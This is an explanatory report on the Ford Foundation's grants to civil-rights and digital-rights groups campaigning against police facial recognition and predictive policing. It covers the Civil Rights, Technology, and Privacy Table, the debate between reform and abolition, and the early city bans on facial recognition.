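# Ford Foundation support for campaigns against facial recognition and surveillance technology

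## What does the Ford Foundation fund, and how does the money reach the campaigns?

The Ford Foundation is a private foundation in New York with an endowment of about $18 billion. It funds nonprofits that work on inequality, civil rights and democracy. For more than a decade, its grantees have included groups that campaign against the use of facial recognition, predictive policing and other surveillance technology by US police and government agencies. Ford usually lets these groups spend its grants on any part of their work, so it is hard to trace its money to any one campaign.

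The Ford Foundation is independent of Ford Motor Company. *The $18 billion Ford Foundation is getting its biggest overhaul since 2015* (Lake, 2026) describes how the two separated. Edsel Ford, the son of Henry Ford, set up the foundation in 1936 with $25,000. Edsel died in 1943 and Henry in 1947, and their bequests made it one of the largest foundations in the world. Under Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, it brought in trustees from outside the family, moved to New York in 1953 and eventually sold its stake in the carmaker. The foundation has funded legal advocacy since the late 1960s, when it began supporting civil-rights lawsuits, and it helped build public interest law into a field.

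The Ford Foundation's endowment, which rises and falls with the markets, stood at $13 billion in 2019. The foundation reported assets of just over $20 billion and about $905 million in grants paid on its tax return for 2021. In 2022 it made 1,797 grants, with a median of $250,000.

### What the technologies do

Facial recognition software compares images of faces. It finds a face in a photograph or video frame, converts it into a set of numbers called a template, and measures how similar that template is to others. A phone that unlocks when it recognizes its owner compares one face with one stored image, which engineers call verification. The campaigns chiefly oppose identification, in which the software searches for one face in a database of many, such as mugshots or driver's license photos. The search usually returns a list of likely matches, ranked by similarity, for an officer to review.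 Depending on how the agency sets up the system, the list can contain names even when the right person is not in the database.

Predictive policing software uses past data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. Place-based tools use the times and locations of reported crimes to mark the blocks where more seem likely, so that commanders can send patrols there. Person-based tools score individuals, often using arrest records, on how likely they are to commit or suffer violence. Both kinds rely largely on police records, which reflect where officers have looked as well as where crime has occurred.

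### The Technology and Society program

Most of Ford's grants on digital rights and surveillance have come from its Technology and Society program. *Technology & Society*, a Ford strategy sheet from January 2021, lists an annual budget of $14 million and 118 grantees for the program. Ford describes $7 million as international but does not say whether this is part of the $14 million. The sheet also includes a budget of $38 million for 27 grantees under BUILD (Building Institutions and Networks), a Ford scheme that combined flexible grants with money to strengthen grantees as organizations. Another $50 million, for 2020 to 2022, went to a fund for "public interest technology", Ford's term for putting people with technical skills to work in government and nonprofits.

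The aim to "disrupt pervasive surveillance" is one of many policy goals in the sheet. The others concern affordable broadband, net neutrality (the rule that internet providers treat all traffic alike), privacy rights, algorithmic bias, disinformation and competition among technology companies. Ford did not divide the $14 million by goal, so the sheet doesn't show how much of it went to fighting surveillance.

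Ford wrote that biased algorithms "have led to more police in communities of color", and that technologies "from facial recognition to artificial intelligence" must be designed and governed to protect rights. It did not call for a ban, but it counted city and state bans on facial recognition among the results of the Civil Rights, Technology, and Privacy Table, a forum of grantees that it set up in 2011.

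### The grants on record

Individual grants show what Ford funds better than the program's budget does. Ford's public database, described on its *Awarded grants* page, lists every grant it has awarded since 2006. A typical entry, *For the Project on Speech, Privacy and Technology*, gives the purpose, amount, approval date, start and end dates, and type of an early grant to the ACLU Foundation, the charitable arm of the American Civil Liberties Union. That was a project grant for work on privacy and civil liberties "in the digital age". The stated purpose of a general support grant is much broader. *General support to advocate for media and technology policies*, for instance, covers more or less everything its recipient, the Oakland group MediaJustice, exists to do.

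Other records provide some of the missing details. Grantable's *The Center for Media Justice* uses tax returns to list payments to MediaJustice under its former name. The Electronic Privacy Information Center in Washington (EPIC, 2024) announced a multi-year grant but did not give the amount. The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology, announced $2.5 million in funding.

The remaining groups in the table are Color Of Change, a racial-justice organization; Upturn, a Washington research and advocacy group; Fight for the Future, a digital-rights campaign group; and Lucy Parsons Labs in Chicago. "Social Bond" marks money from the bond Ford issued in 2020 to raise extra funds for nonprofits.

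| Grantee | Approved | Amount | Term | Kind of grant | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACLU Foundation | May 2013 | $600,000 | June 2013 to May 2015 | Project: speech, privacy and technology | Ford Foundation |
| ACLU Foundation | Oct 2020 | $8,000,000 | Five years | General support, Social Bond | Ford Foundation |
| ACLU Foundation | Apr 2021 | $1,800,000 | Mar 2021 to Feb 2022 | General support | Ford Foundation |
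| ACLU Foundation | Apr 2023 | $2,400,000 | Apr 2023 to Mar 2025 | General support | Ford Foundation |
| Color Of Change Education Fund | Apr 2017, raised June 2019 | $8,250,000 | Dec 2016 to Nov 2021 | General support, BUILD | Ford Foundation |
| Color Of Change Education Fund | May 2021 | $5,000,000 | May 2021 to Apr 2026 | General support, Social Bond | Ford Foundation |
| Color Of Change Education Fund | Dec 2024 | $2,200,000 | Nov 2024 to Oct 2026 | General support | Ford Foundation |
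| MediaJustice | Aug 2017, raised July 2020 | $3,065,000 | July 2017 to Mar 2022 | General support, BUILD | Ford Foundation |
| MediaJustice | June 2020 | $75,000 | May 2020 to Apr 2021 | Project: digital equity coalition, leadership institute | Ford Foundation |
| MediaJustice | Nov 2020 | $1,000,000 | Nov 2020 to Oct 2025 | General support, Social Bond | Ford Foundation |
| MediaJustice | Nov 2020 | $24,500 | Oct 2020 to Sept 2021 | Project: research on disinformation and technology | Ford Foundation |
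| MediaJustice | 2021 | $50,000 | Not given | Project: senior fellowship | Grantable |
| Upturn | July 2013 | $338,000 | July 2013 to June 2014 | Project: privacy and data, finance, voter registration | Ford Foundation |
| Upturn | Sept 2014 | $480,000 | Aug 2014 to July 2015 | Project: privacy and data, finance | Ford Foundation |
| Upturn | Oct 2017 | $525,000 | Oct 2017 to Sept 2018 | General support, BUILD | Ford Foundation |
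| Upturn | Aug 2018, raised May 2019 | $3,050,000 | July 2018 to June 2022 | General support, BUILD | Ford Foundation |
| Upturn | Nov 2021 | $850,000 | Oct 2021 to Sept 2026 | General support, Social Bond | Ford Foundation |
| Upturn | Nov 2022, raised Mar 2024 | $5,500,000 | Sept 2022 to Aug 2027 | General support, BUILD | Ford Foundation |
| Fight for the Future Education Fund | Jan 2015 | $75,000 | Jan to Dec 2015 | Project: net neutrality | Ford Foundation |
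| Fight for the Future Education Fund | Mar 2016 | $250,000 | Jan 2016 to Dec 2017 | General support | Ford Foundation |
| Fight for the Future Education Fund | Apr 2023, raised July 2024 | $600,000 | July 2023 to June 2025 | General support | Ford Foundation |
| Fight for the Future Education Fund | Sept 2025 | $1,015,000 | July 2025 to June 2026 | General support, BUILD | Ford Foundation |
| The Markup | Sept 2021 | $2,500,000 | Not given | Social Bond | The Markup |
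| Lucy Parsons Labs | Oct 2023 | $200,000 | Oct 2023 to Sept 2026 | General support | Ford Foundation |
| EPIC | Announced Nov 2024 | Not given | Multi-year | General support | EPIC |

Excluding EPIC's grant, the awards total nearly $48 million. Only about $1.6 million of that went to projects with a narrow stated purpose, and none of those purposes mentions facial recognition, predictive policing or the police. The closest are the ACLU Foundation's 2013 project and the two early grants to Upturn. The Upturn grants paid it to help members of a "Civil Rights Roundtable" (apparently an early name for the Table) engage with questions of privacy and data, and also covered research on big data and access to finance.

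The $48 million is therefore an upper limit on what these grants put into surveillance work, and the true figure may be a small fraction of it. The largest award, $8.25 million to Color Of Change, was for holding governments and corporations to account on racial justice in general. Ford tagged it with topics including civil rights, education and "fair economies", but not "Technology". Some of the money may have paid people who worked on surveillance, but the record doesn't show how much.

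Upturn's work is nearly as broad. The MacArthur Foundation, which gave it $900,000 in 2024, lists policing as one of Upturn's fields, along with criminal courts, credit, housing, employment and public benefits. Lucy Parsons Labs is the most specialized of the recipients. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Lucy Parsons Labs*, it investigates technologies that public and private bodies use against people, teaches the public about surveillance in Chicago and elsewhere, and works with law firms on court challenges. It received the smallest total in the table, $200,000 over three years. In 2025, MacArthur gave it $400,000 for two years.

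Tax returns show that Ford paid MediaJustice about $3.6 million from 2020 to 2024, by Grantable's count, or 55 percent of the $6.5 million in recorded grants from nine funders. Most of these payments are installments of awards already in the table, so the two sets of figures cannot be added together. The $800,000 and $700,000 that Ford paid in 2023 and 2024 probably belong to a later award, since the 2017 one ended in March 2022. Ford let MediaJustice choose how to spend its money, whereas Warsh-Mott Legacy, a much smaller funder, gave $30,000 a year from 2022 to 2024 and marked it "surveillance program".

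### Why general support matters

Nonprofit Brief's *Ford Foundation Sets a 50% Floor for Multiyear General Operating Support* (2026) explains that general support funds an organization and its work broadly, within the terms of the grant agreement, while the recipient of a project grant must spend it on the work the grant names. An organization can use general support to pay the rent, the bookkeeper and the lawyer, and can move the money from one campaign to another when the news changes.

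Under section 4945 of the US tax code, a private foundation owes a tax starting at 20 percent of any money it spends to influence legislation. Every foundation must state on its annual return whether it spent money this way. Grants earmarked for lobbying count, and "legislation" includes the acts of a city council, so Ford would risk the tax if it earmarked a grant for persuading a council to ban facial recognition.

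A public charity, which typically draws its money from a wide range of donors, has more room to lobby. It may lobby as long as this is not a substantial part of what it does, or it may choose a fixed formula that allows 20 percent of the first $500,000 it spends on its mission in a year, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million. Under the formula, a group that spends $2 million a year can spend up to $250,000 on lobbying. Some of that may lawfully come from a foundation's general support grant, provided the foundation did not earmark it for lobbying and the charity decides for itself to spend the money that way.

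But the lobbying rule cannot fully explain Ford's preference. Lawsuits, public records requests and most research fall outside the legal definition of lobbying, so Ford could pay for them by name, as it did with the ACLU Foundation's privacy project in 2013. Ford itself explains the preference in terms of results. "Organizations do their best work when funders get out of the way," Noorain Khan, its chief innovation officer, said in a November 2026 release.

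The $8 million Social Bond grant to the ACLU Foundation shows how hard this makes it to trace the money. Spread evenly over five years, the grant is $1.6 million a year. It overlapped with a one-year grant of $1.8 million approved in April 2021, so Ford's support for that year was about $3.4 million. If the ACLU Foundation's yearly income is $100 million, a round and conservative figure, the Social Bond grant supplied 1.6 percent of it and the two grants together supplied 3.4 percent. Besides surveillance, the ACLU Foundation works on voting, immigration, prisons, free speech and much else.

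The grant record doesn't show how much of that money reached campaigns against facial recognition. If it was spread evenly across the ACLU Foundation's spending, the Social Bond grant supplied 1.6 cents of every dollar spent on such a campaign. But Ford's money might equally have gone into a voting-rights case, or covered the rent and freed another donor's money to pay the privacy lawyers. Ford's influence depends on what the ACLU Foundation would have cut without the grant, which can't be determined from its accounts. At MediaJustice, Ford supplied more than half of the recorded grant money, so losing that support would plausibly have meant fewer staff, though MediaJustice decided what the staff worked on.

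### Where things stand in late 2026

Some of Ford's newer money for technology work goes through a pool. In the Ford Foundation's May 2026 release, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, ten philanthropic partners, including the MacArthur, Mozilla and Mellon foundations, announced $8 million for 12 organizations and another $10 million for an open call that summer. Ten groups received $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute, a policy research center, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which works on civil liberties online. The other $3 million went to AI Civics, a project led by the research institute Data & Society with the Digital Public Library of America, to bring people together in libraries and ask how communities can have a voice in the use of AI.

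None of the grant descriptions mentions facial recognition or police surveillance. The description of the Center for Democracy and Technology's grant comes closest, since it mentions civil rights and civil liberties. The pool's stated focus areas are democracy, workers' rights, journalism and education. The release does not break down contributions by partner, so Ford's share of any grant is unknown.

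In October, Heather Gerken, a constitutional lawyer who had become Ford's president less than a year before, announced a larger change. Ford's grantmaking would move to seven programs: racial justice, gender equality, safety and justice, global cooperation, inclusive economies, democratic governance and the rule of law, and information, which Ford calls a public good. None is named for technology, but several could plausibly fund work on surveillance. Luttig (2026), in *The Ford Foundation and Its President Heather Gerken Answer America’s Call*, quotes Ford's description of the democratic governance program, which covers "civil rights and civil liberties". Safety and justice would be a natural fit for work on policing. The information program seems less likely, since Ford describes it as covering the media and the information people rely on. As of early December 2026, Ford does not appear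 to have said which program will fund the surveillance work, and it plans to publish the detailed strategies in stages during 2027.

In the meantime, the staff will move into three temporary units, which from January 2027 will manage existing grants and make new ones. *The Ford Foundation, one of the world's largest grantmakers* (Pollard, 2026) reported that Ford expects to give about $700 million in 2027 and will eventually close some programs. Ford would not say which of its more than 2,300 grantees will lose funding. Nick Turner, the executive vice president for programs, said it was "too early to say".

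It is easier to see how Ford gives its money than where the money ends up. Ford has ended BUILD as a separate scheme and promised to put at least half of its yearly program budget into general support lasting three to five years. From 2028 it will set aside another 5 percent for strengthening grantees as institutions. These changes may well make funding steadier for groups that keep it, but they won't make the money easier for outsiders to trace.

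Among the awards in the table with a known end date, only Upturn's $5.5 million award extends beyond 2026, to August 2027. Color Of Change's latest listed grant ended in October, and those to Lucy Parsons Labs and Fight for the Future ended earlier in the year. Unless Ford has already renewed their grants, these groups will be applying to a temporary unit before the program that might take them on has published a strategy.

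## How did Ford help make surveillance a civil-rights issue?

Ford lets most grantees choose their own work, but it was more directly involved in the Civil Rights, Technology, and Privacy Table. It brought the members together, chose the host and paid for expert help. Through the Table, large civil-rights organizations that had said little in public about surveillance began to take positions on it. Ford did not invent the argument these organizations made. Some activists who agree with that argument reject the rules the organizations proposed.

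### Two objections to surveillance

People who object to surveillance on privacy grounds argue that the government should not watch anyone it has no reason to suspect. Their objection is the same for people of every race, and their remedy is to limit surveillance, for example by requiring a warrant.

People who object to surveillance on civil-rights grounds argue that it burdens some groups more than others. OtherWords' *Surveillance Isn't Colorblind* quotes Alvaro Bedoya, who founded the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown University's law school, as saying "Everyone is being watched, but not equally." On this view, police aim surveillance mainly at Black people, immigrants and other groups they already watch closely, and its errors harm the same people most. The remedies are those of anti-discrimination law, such as testing software for bias and checking whom the police use it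 on.

*The Perpetual Line-Up* (Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle, 2016) describes Chris Wilson, a Black student whom Florida police arrested for trespass in February 2016 at a protest over the treatment of Black students at the state fair. Wilson paid a fine and did community service to have the charge dropped. But the mug shot had probably gone into two face recognition databases, one run by the FBI and one by a county sheriff. If so, police at Wilson's next protest could identify Wilson from a photograph alone.

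If the software became much better at telling Black faces apart, the police would be less likely to mistake Wilson for a robbery suspect. That would answer only part of the civil-rights objection, because police arrest Black people at higher rates and so hold more of their mug shots. It wouldn't answer the privacy objection, because Wilson still couldn't protest anonymously and the police could be more confident that they had the right name.

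Advocates often use both arguments together. The Ford Foundation's *How government use of big data can harm communities* gives the example of officers who enter someone's home because of a predictive policing program, which turns a privacy concern into a criminal justice concern. In February 2026, the ACLU of Wisconsin wrote that surveillance in the United States starts with Black communities and then spreads to everyone else.

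### From net neutrality to the Table

The Table grew out of a dispute over net neutrality in the 2000s, which set long-established civil-rights organizations against technology-policy groups, media-justice groups and newer racial-justice groups. Ford was funding both sides. It writes in *Lessons from Ford's efforts to strengthen collaboration in civil rights, technology* that the fight at times "became ugly" and that it wanted its grantees to stop spending their money on fighting each other.

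In 2011 the Ford Foundation convened ten organizations, including four civil-rights groups and six groups that worked on media justice or technology. Ford's *Lessons from the Table* lists the civil-rights groups as the NAACP, the National Urban League, the National Council of La Raza (now UnidosUS) and the Leadership Conference Education Fund, the research arm of a coalition of about 200 groups. The other six included Free Press, Consumer Reports and the Center for Media Justice (now MediaJustice). Ford asked the Education Fund to host monthly meetings in Washington because it had run such forums before and because the older civil-rights groups already belonged to the coalition.

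The members first worked together on the price of phone calls from prison and on "bill shock", the unexpectedly large phone bill, and took up surveillance later. Ford commissioned a polling firm to test messages on both phone issues, and members traveled together to Atlanta, Chicago and New York to watch focus groups. In 2012 Ford took them on a retreat in rural Maine, which left time for private conversation as well as formal sessions, and retreats became regular. Ford also gave members separate grants for travel, partly to make clear that it expected them to attend.

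Consultants did much of the technical work. They analyzed data, wrote reports on subjects including facial recognition and predictive policing, and helped members draft position statements and comments to government agencies. This was probably the most practical help the Table offered, because it let civil-rights groups without technical staff take informed positions on police algorithms.

By 2017 the Table had more than 30 members, including the ACLU Foundation, Color Of Change, Upturn and the Georgetown center. In 2018 and 2019 it had 13 working groups. To form one, a member proposed a topic, volunteered to lead the group and invited others, including people from outside the Table. One group worked on facial recognition and other biometric surveillance, another on policing technology, and others on the surveillance of immigrants and police monitoring of social media. The rest worked on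 topics ranging from broadband subsidies to the security of the 2020 census.

### What the members asked for

In February 2014, during a 90-day White House review of big data, 14 organizations released the *Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data*. Ford's list of Table members includes every signer or a sister organization. According to The Leadership Conference's *Civil and Human Rights Orgs Speak Out for the First Time* (2014), this was the first time national civil-rights groups had spoken publicly about what privacy and big data meant for communities of color, women and other disadvantaged groups.

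The signers set out five principles. They wanted clear limits and audits for surveillance tools that can assemble detailed information about a person or group. They asked that automated decisions about jobs, health, education and lending "operate fairly for all communities", with independent review where necessary. They also called for search warrants and other independent oversight of the police, more control for individuals over data that companies hold, and a right to see and correct inaccurate records.

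Privacy advocates could have supported most of this, but the signers gave civil-rights reasons for it. They wrote that warrants matter especially to communities of color and religious minorities because the police scrutinize these groups more. They did not mention facial recognition or ask for a ban on any technology.

According to a coalition letter published by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2022), the Obama administration's big-data reports acknowledged that the principles had helped inform them. The Leadership Conference and other groups updated the principles in 2020. The new version includes limits on profiling and surveillance and calls for more oversight, according to the MacArthur Foundation's summary.

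The statement on predictive policing, which 17 groups signed in August 2016, was much angrier. Upturn, which had received Ford grants for its work with the Table, said in *Predictive policing is happening now and police could learn a lesson* that it had helped draft the statement. In the ACLU's *Predictive Policing Today* (2016), the signers called American policing "systemically biased against communities of color". They argued that police records are a poor measure of all crime, so software that relies on them sends more enforcement to places that already have a lot of it and makes that choice look objective.

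The signers did not ask for a ban. They wanted vendors and police to disclose what data a system uses and how it works, and independent experts to test it before departments adopted it widely. They said police should publish audits of its effects by race and neighborhood, and should never treat a computer's forecast as a reason for a stop, search or arrest. They also saw good uses for prediction, such as directing social services to people who need them and spotting officers at risk of misconduct.

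The Georgetown study followed in October. Garvie and colleagues had spent a year on it and sent records requests to more than 100 police departments. They estimated that police could search the faces of over 117 million Americans, about half of the country's adults, largely because at least 26 states let them search or request searches of driver's license photos. Of 52 agencies that had used the technology, only four had a publicly available policy on it. Nine said they audited officers' searches for misuse, but only one supplied documents showing that its audits worked.

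In the study's acknowledgements, the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law listed Ford, the Open Society Foundations and others as its supporters, but gave no amounts. It also thanked its communications firm, Spitfire Strategies, which was one of the Table's consultants.

Most of the 117 million had never been arrested, so the figure was mainly a finding about privacy. "Innocent people don't belong in criminal databases," Bedoya said in Georgetown Law's *Half of All American Adults are in a Police Face Recognition Database* (2016). The civil-rights finding was that the software might be least accurate on Black people, who were also likely to be overrepresented in mug shot databases.

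Garvie and colleagues called police use of face recognition "inevitable" and wrote that they did not aim to stop it. They proposed a law that would require police to have reasonable suspicion before any search, and a court order based on probable cause before searching license photos. It would let police scan live video only as a last resort in life-threatening emergencies. They wanted an outright ban only on using the technology to track people because of their politics, religion, race or ethnicity.

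On the same day, 52 organizations wrote to the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, in a letter published by the ACLU (2016). They asked the division to include surveillance technology in its investigations of police departments and examine whether it had a disparate impact on communities of color, meaning that it affected them more heavily, whether or not anyone intended it. They also asked the division to help the FBI examine its own use of face recognition, though neither request would by itself have stopped any searches.

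In the letter, the civil-rights argument let the signers invoke a law that a complaint about privacy alone could not have used. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination in programs that receive federal money, and the sheriff in Pinellas County, Florida, had started a face recognition program with a Justice Department grant. The signers argued that the government might have to withdraw the funds if such systems contributed to racial disparities.

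### An argument older than the Table

In April 2016, five years after the Table first met, Bedoya still saw a huge gap between the debate about government spying that Edward Snowden's leaks had set off in 2013 and the debate about policing in Black neighborhoods. Georgetown Law's *The Color of Surveillance* describes the two as conversations that "rarely intersect". So the Table had not yet done much to change the wider public debate.

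Bedoya and Paul Butler, a Georgetown law professor, held a conference that month to connect them. According to The Intercept's *Surveillance Debate Gets a Needed Dose of Racial Perspective* (2016), the conference began with 18th-century "lantern laws", which forced enslaved people to carry a light at night, and then covered the FBI's monitoring of Martin Luther King Jr. and the Department of Homeland Security's monitoring of Black Lives Matter activists.

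Some of Ford's grantees came from families that had been under surveillance. Cyril, who led the Center for Media Justice, grew up with a mother whom the FBI had watched since the 1960s for her part in the Black liberation movement. The bureau sent her file to the New York jails where she supervised mental health programs, and corrections officials barred her from entering them. Cyril could already argue from experience that surveillance was a civil-rights issue. Ford could offer research to support that argument and a place alongside much larger organizations.

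### Rules or abolition?

By Ford's account, some grassroots groups "chafed" at what they saw as the Table's excessive attention to legal detail and policy analysis. Small organizations and those far from Washington struggled to spare staff time for it. For a while, turnover also made it hard to keep the membership racially diverse and to balance policy groups with groups representing the people most affected.

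Ford commissioned an evaluation in 2017 and concluded from the experience that the Table was good for producing shared principles, letters and scorecards. Ford thought it "unrealistic" to expect the whole group to campaign for policy reform, because members disagreed too much. It had wanted a looser body than a coalition, so that members could work together without having to take a common position. Even so, Ford credits the Table with organizing a campaign to stop Immigration and Customs Enforcement from using predictive software to vet immigrants.

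A deeper dispute is over whether to regulate police surveillance at all. In 2016 the ACLU and 17 other national organizations launched Community Control Over Police Surveillance, a campaign for surveillance oversight ordinances. Before police in a city with such a law can acquire a surveillance technology, they must publish information about it, including its possible effects on civil rights, and then go through a public hearing and win a city council vote.

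After a police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020, Chad Marlow and Gillian Ganesan of the ACLU made the case for surveillance ordinances to abolitionists in an article for the ACLU of Florida. They warned that police departments that lose funding may replace officers with cheaper surveillance, as they say happened in Camden, New Jersey, after the city's police department was dissolved in 2013. An ordinance would let the city council block that surveillance, and could also ban some technologies outright, as San Francisco's did for facial recognition.

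The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a volunteer-run group that wants to abolish police surveillance in Los Angeles and eventually the police, calls such laws "surveillance bureaucracy". Its *Fuck the Police, Trust the People* (2020) argues that the police control the process and can then claim public approval. The coalition also published emails from 2015 in which an ACLU official sent a draft ordinance to a deputy chief of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) and invited suggestions. Khan and White, in *Police Surveillance Can't Be Reformed. It Must Be Abolished*, add that a majority vote cannot make surveillance just, since most white Americans once approved of segregation.

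Both sides accept bans, and the coalition wants them for police surveillance of faces, movement and much else. They disagree about whether a council's vote on technology it has not banned restrains the police or helps them justify using it.

The coalition's best evidence comes from Brian Hofer, who supports the ordinances and runs the reform group Secure Justice. In the LPE Project's *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform*, the coalition quotes him telling the LAPD that under his model "no surveillance proposal has been permanently rejected". That is an awkward record for a law meant to give the community control, though councils may have attached strict conditions, or police may have held back proposals they expected to lose.

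Khan and White's other examples are weaker. They cite the LAPD, which adopted a facial recognition program although more than 98 percent of public comments opposed it, but Los Angeles had no oversight ordinance, partly because the coalition had defeated one. They also cite New York's POST Act, which lets the police write their own surveillance policies, but that law does not require a council vote.

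The coalition's own victories also partly support the ACLU's argument. In 2019 the LAPD ended LASER, which scored individuals and marked zones for extra policing, and in April 2020 it dropped PredPol, which forecast where crime would happen. The coalition credits grassroots organizing for both. But that same April, the LAPD announced a new data-driven policing program. The coalition blames reformers for giving the police the language to repackage such policing. Still, abolishing one tool did not stop the department from adopting another, and Marlow and Ganesan want the ordinances to solve that problem.

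Neither side has conceded. Knock LA's *Stop LAPD Spying Coalition Leads the Charge to End LAPD Collaborations* shows Khan outside police headquarters in March 2026, campaigning against the license plate reader company Flock Safety. In November the ACLU of Georgia called a march on Atlanta's City Hall to demand an oversight ordinance.

### Criticism of Ford's influence

The Table's 2014 principles and its statement on predictive policing asked for rules rather than abolition. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition is not on Ford's list of members, and it says in *Building community power to abolish the police state* that community donations largely fund its work. It is suspicious of foundations in general, and wrote in 2020 that "the history of wealthy funders capturing civil rights advocacy is long."

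The coalition develops the charge in its LPE Project essay, arguing that reform nonprofits help the state absorb pressure from more radical movements. Its main example is the Policing Project at New York University, which took money from police technology companies while helping police departments write rules for those companies' products. Neither essay mentions Ford, which does not sell police technology.

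Still, part of the criticism is accurate. Ford chose whom to bring to the Table, and all the founding members depended on it for grants. It paid for their travel and for consultants who helped write their positions. Ford also lists influencing "the focus of the civil rights and technology fields" among the Table's achievements, which is close to what its critics mean by steering. In Ford's defense, the members chose the working groups' topics and were free to disagree. The coalition gives no example of a group that softened its demands to please Ford.

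Conservatives have attacked Ford for nearly the opposite reason, that it supports radicals. JD Vance, now the vice president, called Ford and other foundations "cancers on American society" in 2021, when he was running for the US Senate. Pollard also quotes his complaint that "we are actively subsidizing the people who are destroying this country", apparently a reference to the foundations' tax exemptions. Vance doesn't mention surveillance in the quoted remarks.

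Heather Gerken, Ford's president, answered such criticism in October 2026 by calling the protection of marginalized communities "central to what we do". She pointed out that Ford had defended free speech in the McCarthy era and insisted that its work was nonpartisan, citing $80 million given that year to groups safeguarding election results. A former Obama White House counsel and an adviser to Republican presidential campaigns co-led one of those groups. Gerken conceded that Ford's work for marginalized communities "isn't always a source of common ground", but she had used her presidential funds to double its immigration budget that year.

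## What part did Ford's grantees play in the facial recognition bans, and have the bans lasted?

Several Ford grantees campaigned for the first bans on facial recognition, but local ACLU affiliates and volunteer groups led most of the fights. No public record links a particular ban to Ford's money. Most of the city bans still appear to be in force, but police have found ways around some of them, and none applies to federal agents.

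### San Francisco, May 2019

On May 14, 2019, San Francisco became the first US city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition. The Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, passed the Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance eight to one, according to Engadget's *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition* (2019).

Supervisor Aaron Peskin sponsored the ordinance, and Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the ACLU of Northern California, helped draft it. Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, traced it to the false arrest of Denise Green, whose car a license plate reader had mistaken for a stolen one. The city paid Green $495,000. MIT Technology Review reported that San Francisco's police were not using facial recognition at the time of the ban. Plate readers, the technology that made the error in Green's case, stayed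 legal under new controls.

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019) made it unlawful for any department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition technology or any information that came from it. The definition covered verification as well as identification. The supervisors gave reasons similar to those the Table's members had been giving. They found that surveillance had been used to "intimidate and oppress certain communities" more than others, and that facial recognition would "exacerbate racial injustice".

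The ban did not apply to private businesses or to federally regulated facilities at the airport and port. The district attorney and the sheriff were exempt during an investigation or prosecution if they certified in writing that they needed a particular technology. They also had to explain how the law would obstruct their work, or declare that explaining this would itself obstruct it. A department could receive a facial recognition result it had not asked for, as long as it logged the result in its annual report.

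Twenty-five groups supported the bill when it left committee on a unanimous vote, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Statement on Unanimous Vote to Advance San Francisco Surveillance Oversight Law*. The same organization's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban* lists 27 supporters on the day the bill passed. They ranged from the local Democratic Socialists to the Tenth Amendment Center, which wants a weaker federal government, and included groups that work on homelessness, immigration, and gay and transgender rights.

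Four of the 27 also appear on Ford's list of Table members: the Center for Media Justice, Color Of Change, Asian Americans Advancing Justice and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group based in San Francisco. Two others, the ACLU of Northern California and a San Francisco lawyers' committee for civil rights, were local counterparts of members. Ford's general support grants to the Center for Media Justice and Color Of Change were active at the time. Fight for the Future was also in the coalition, but one of its listed Ford grants ended in 2017 and the next began in 2023.

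Peskin credited "a vast grassroots coalition" that had worked for similar policies around the Bay Area for years, according to *San Francisco puts the brakes on facial recognition surveillance*. The trade publication Biometric Update reported that Peskin named Color Of Change and the ACLU of Northern California as members. It also quoted a critic, Daniel Castro of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, who thought the ban would leave the city "frozen in time with outdated technology".

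### The ACLU's model ordinance

The ban took up only one subsection of San Francisco's law. Most of the rest was a surveillance oversight ordinance of the kind the ACLU had been promoting since 2016. Under the ACLU's model bill, a city council may approve a technology only if its benefits outweigh its costs and any harm to civil liberties, and if its use won't have a disparate impact on any group.

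In San Francisco's version, a department that wants a new technology first writes an impact report. The report must cover how the technology works, what it costs, where the department may use it, how it could affect civil rights and how it has worked elsewhere. A city technology committee then drafts a policy on who may use the technology and for what, how long the city will keep the data and who else may see them. The committee holds a public hearing and makes a recommendation, and the supervisors vote. A department needs their approval even to apply for a grant or borrow equipment. After approval, the department must report on its use of the technology every year, and the city's controller audits whether it has followed the policy.

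The law covers software "designed to forecast criminal activity", so the police would need a vote for predictive policing as well.

A ready-made text makes it easier for one city to copy another. Brian Hofer, whose group Secure Justice was in the San Francisco coalition, helped draft similar ordinances for Oakland, Berkeley, Davis, Palo Alto, Santa Clara and the region's BART transit system, according to Golden Gate Xpress. An early count in *Surveillance report*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York campaign group, found at least 15 places with such laws. Such laws are still spreading. WAND-TV's *Urbana City Council passes sweeping surveillance tech regulations* reported in August 2026 that the Illinois city's council will now have to approve new police technology and databases.

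### The bans that followed

Oakland already had an oversight ordinance and added a ban to it two months after San Francisco's vote. Boston passed a standalone ban and adopted an oversight ordinance the following year.

| Place | Passed | Who may not use it | Main exceptions | Leading campaigners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | July 2019 | City departments | Results the city did not ask for | Oakland Privacy, Secure Justice, ACLU of Northern California |
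| Boston | June 2020 | City agencies and officials | Evidence about a specific crime that the city did not request; unlocking devices | ACLU of Massachusetts, with local community groups |
| Portland, Oregon | September 2020 | City bureaus, and businesses in places open to the public | Unlocking devices; use that another law requires | PDX Privacy, ACLU of Oregon |
| Vermont | October 2020 | Police statewide, until the legislature authorizes use | Some drone use; since 2021, cases of child sexual exploitation | ACLU of Vermont |

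Oakland Privacy and PDX Privacy are volunteer groups. The ACLU's state affiliates are separate organizations with their own boards and donors, but they share some income with the national ACLU, so Ford's grants to the ACLU Foundation may have helped the affiliates indirectly.

Three of the four laws passed within five months of George Floyd's murder in May 2020, when protests had made councils much more willing to restrict the police. This willingness would have helped the campaigns regardless of who funded them.

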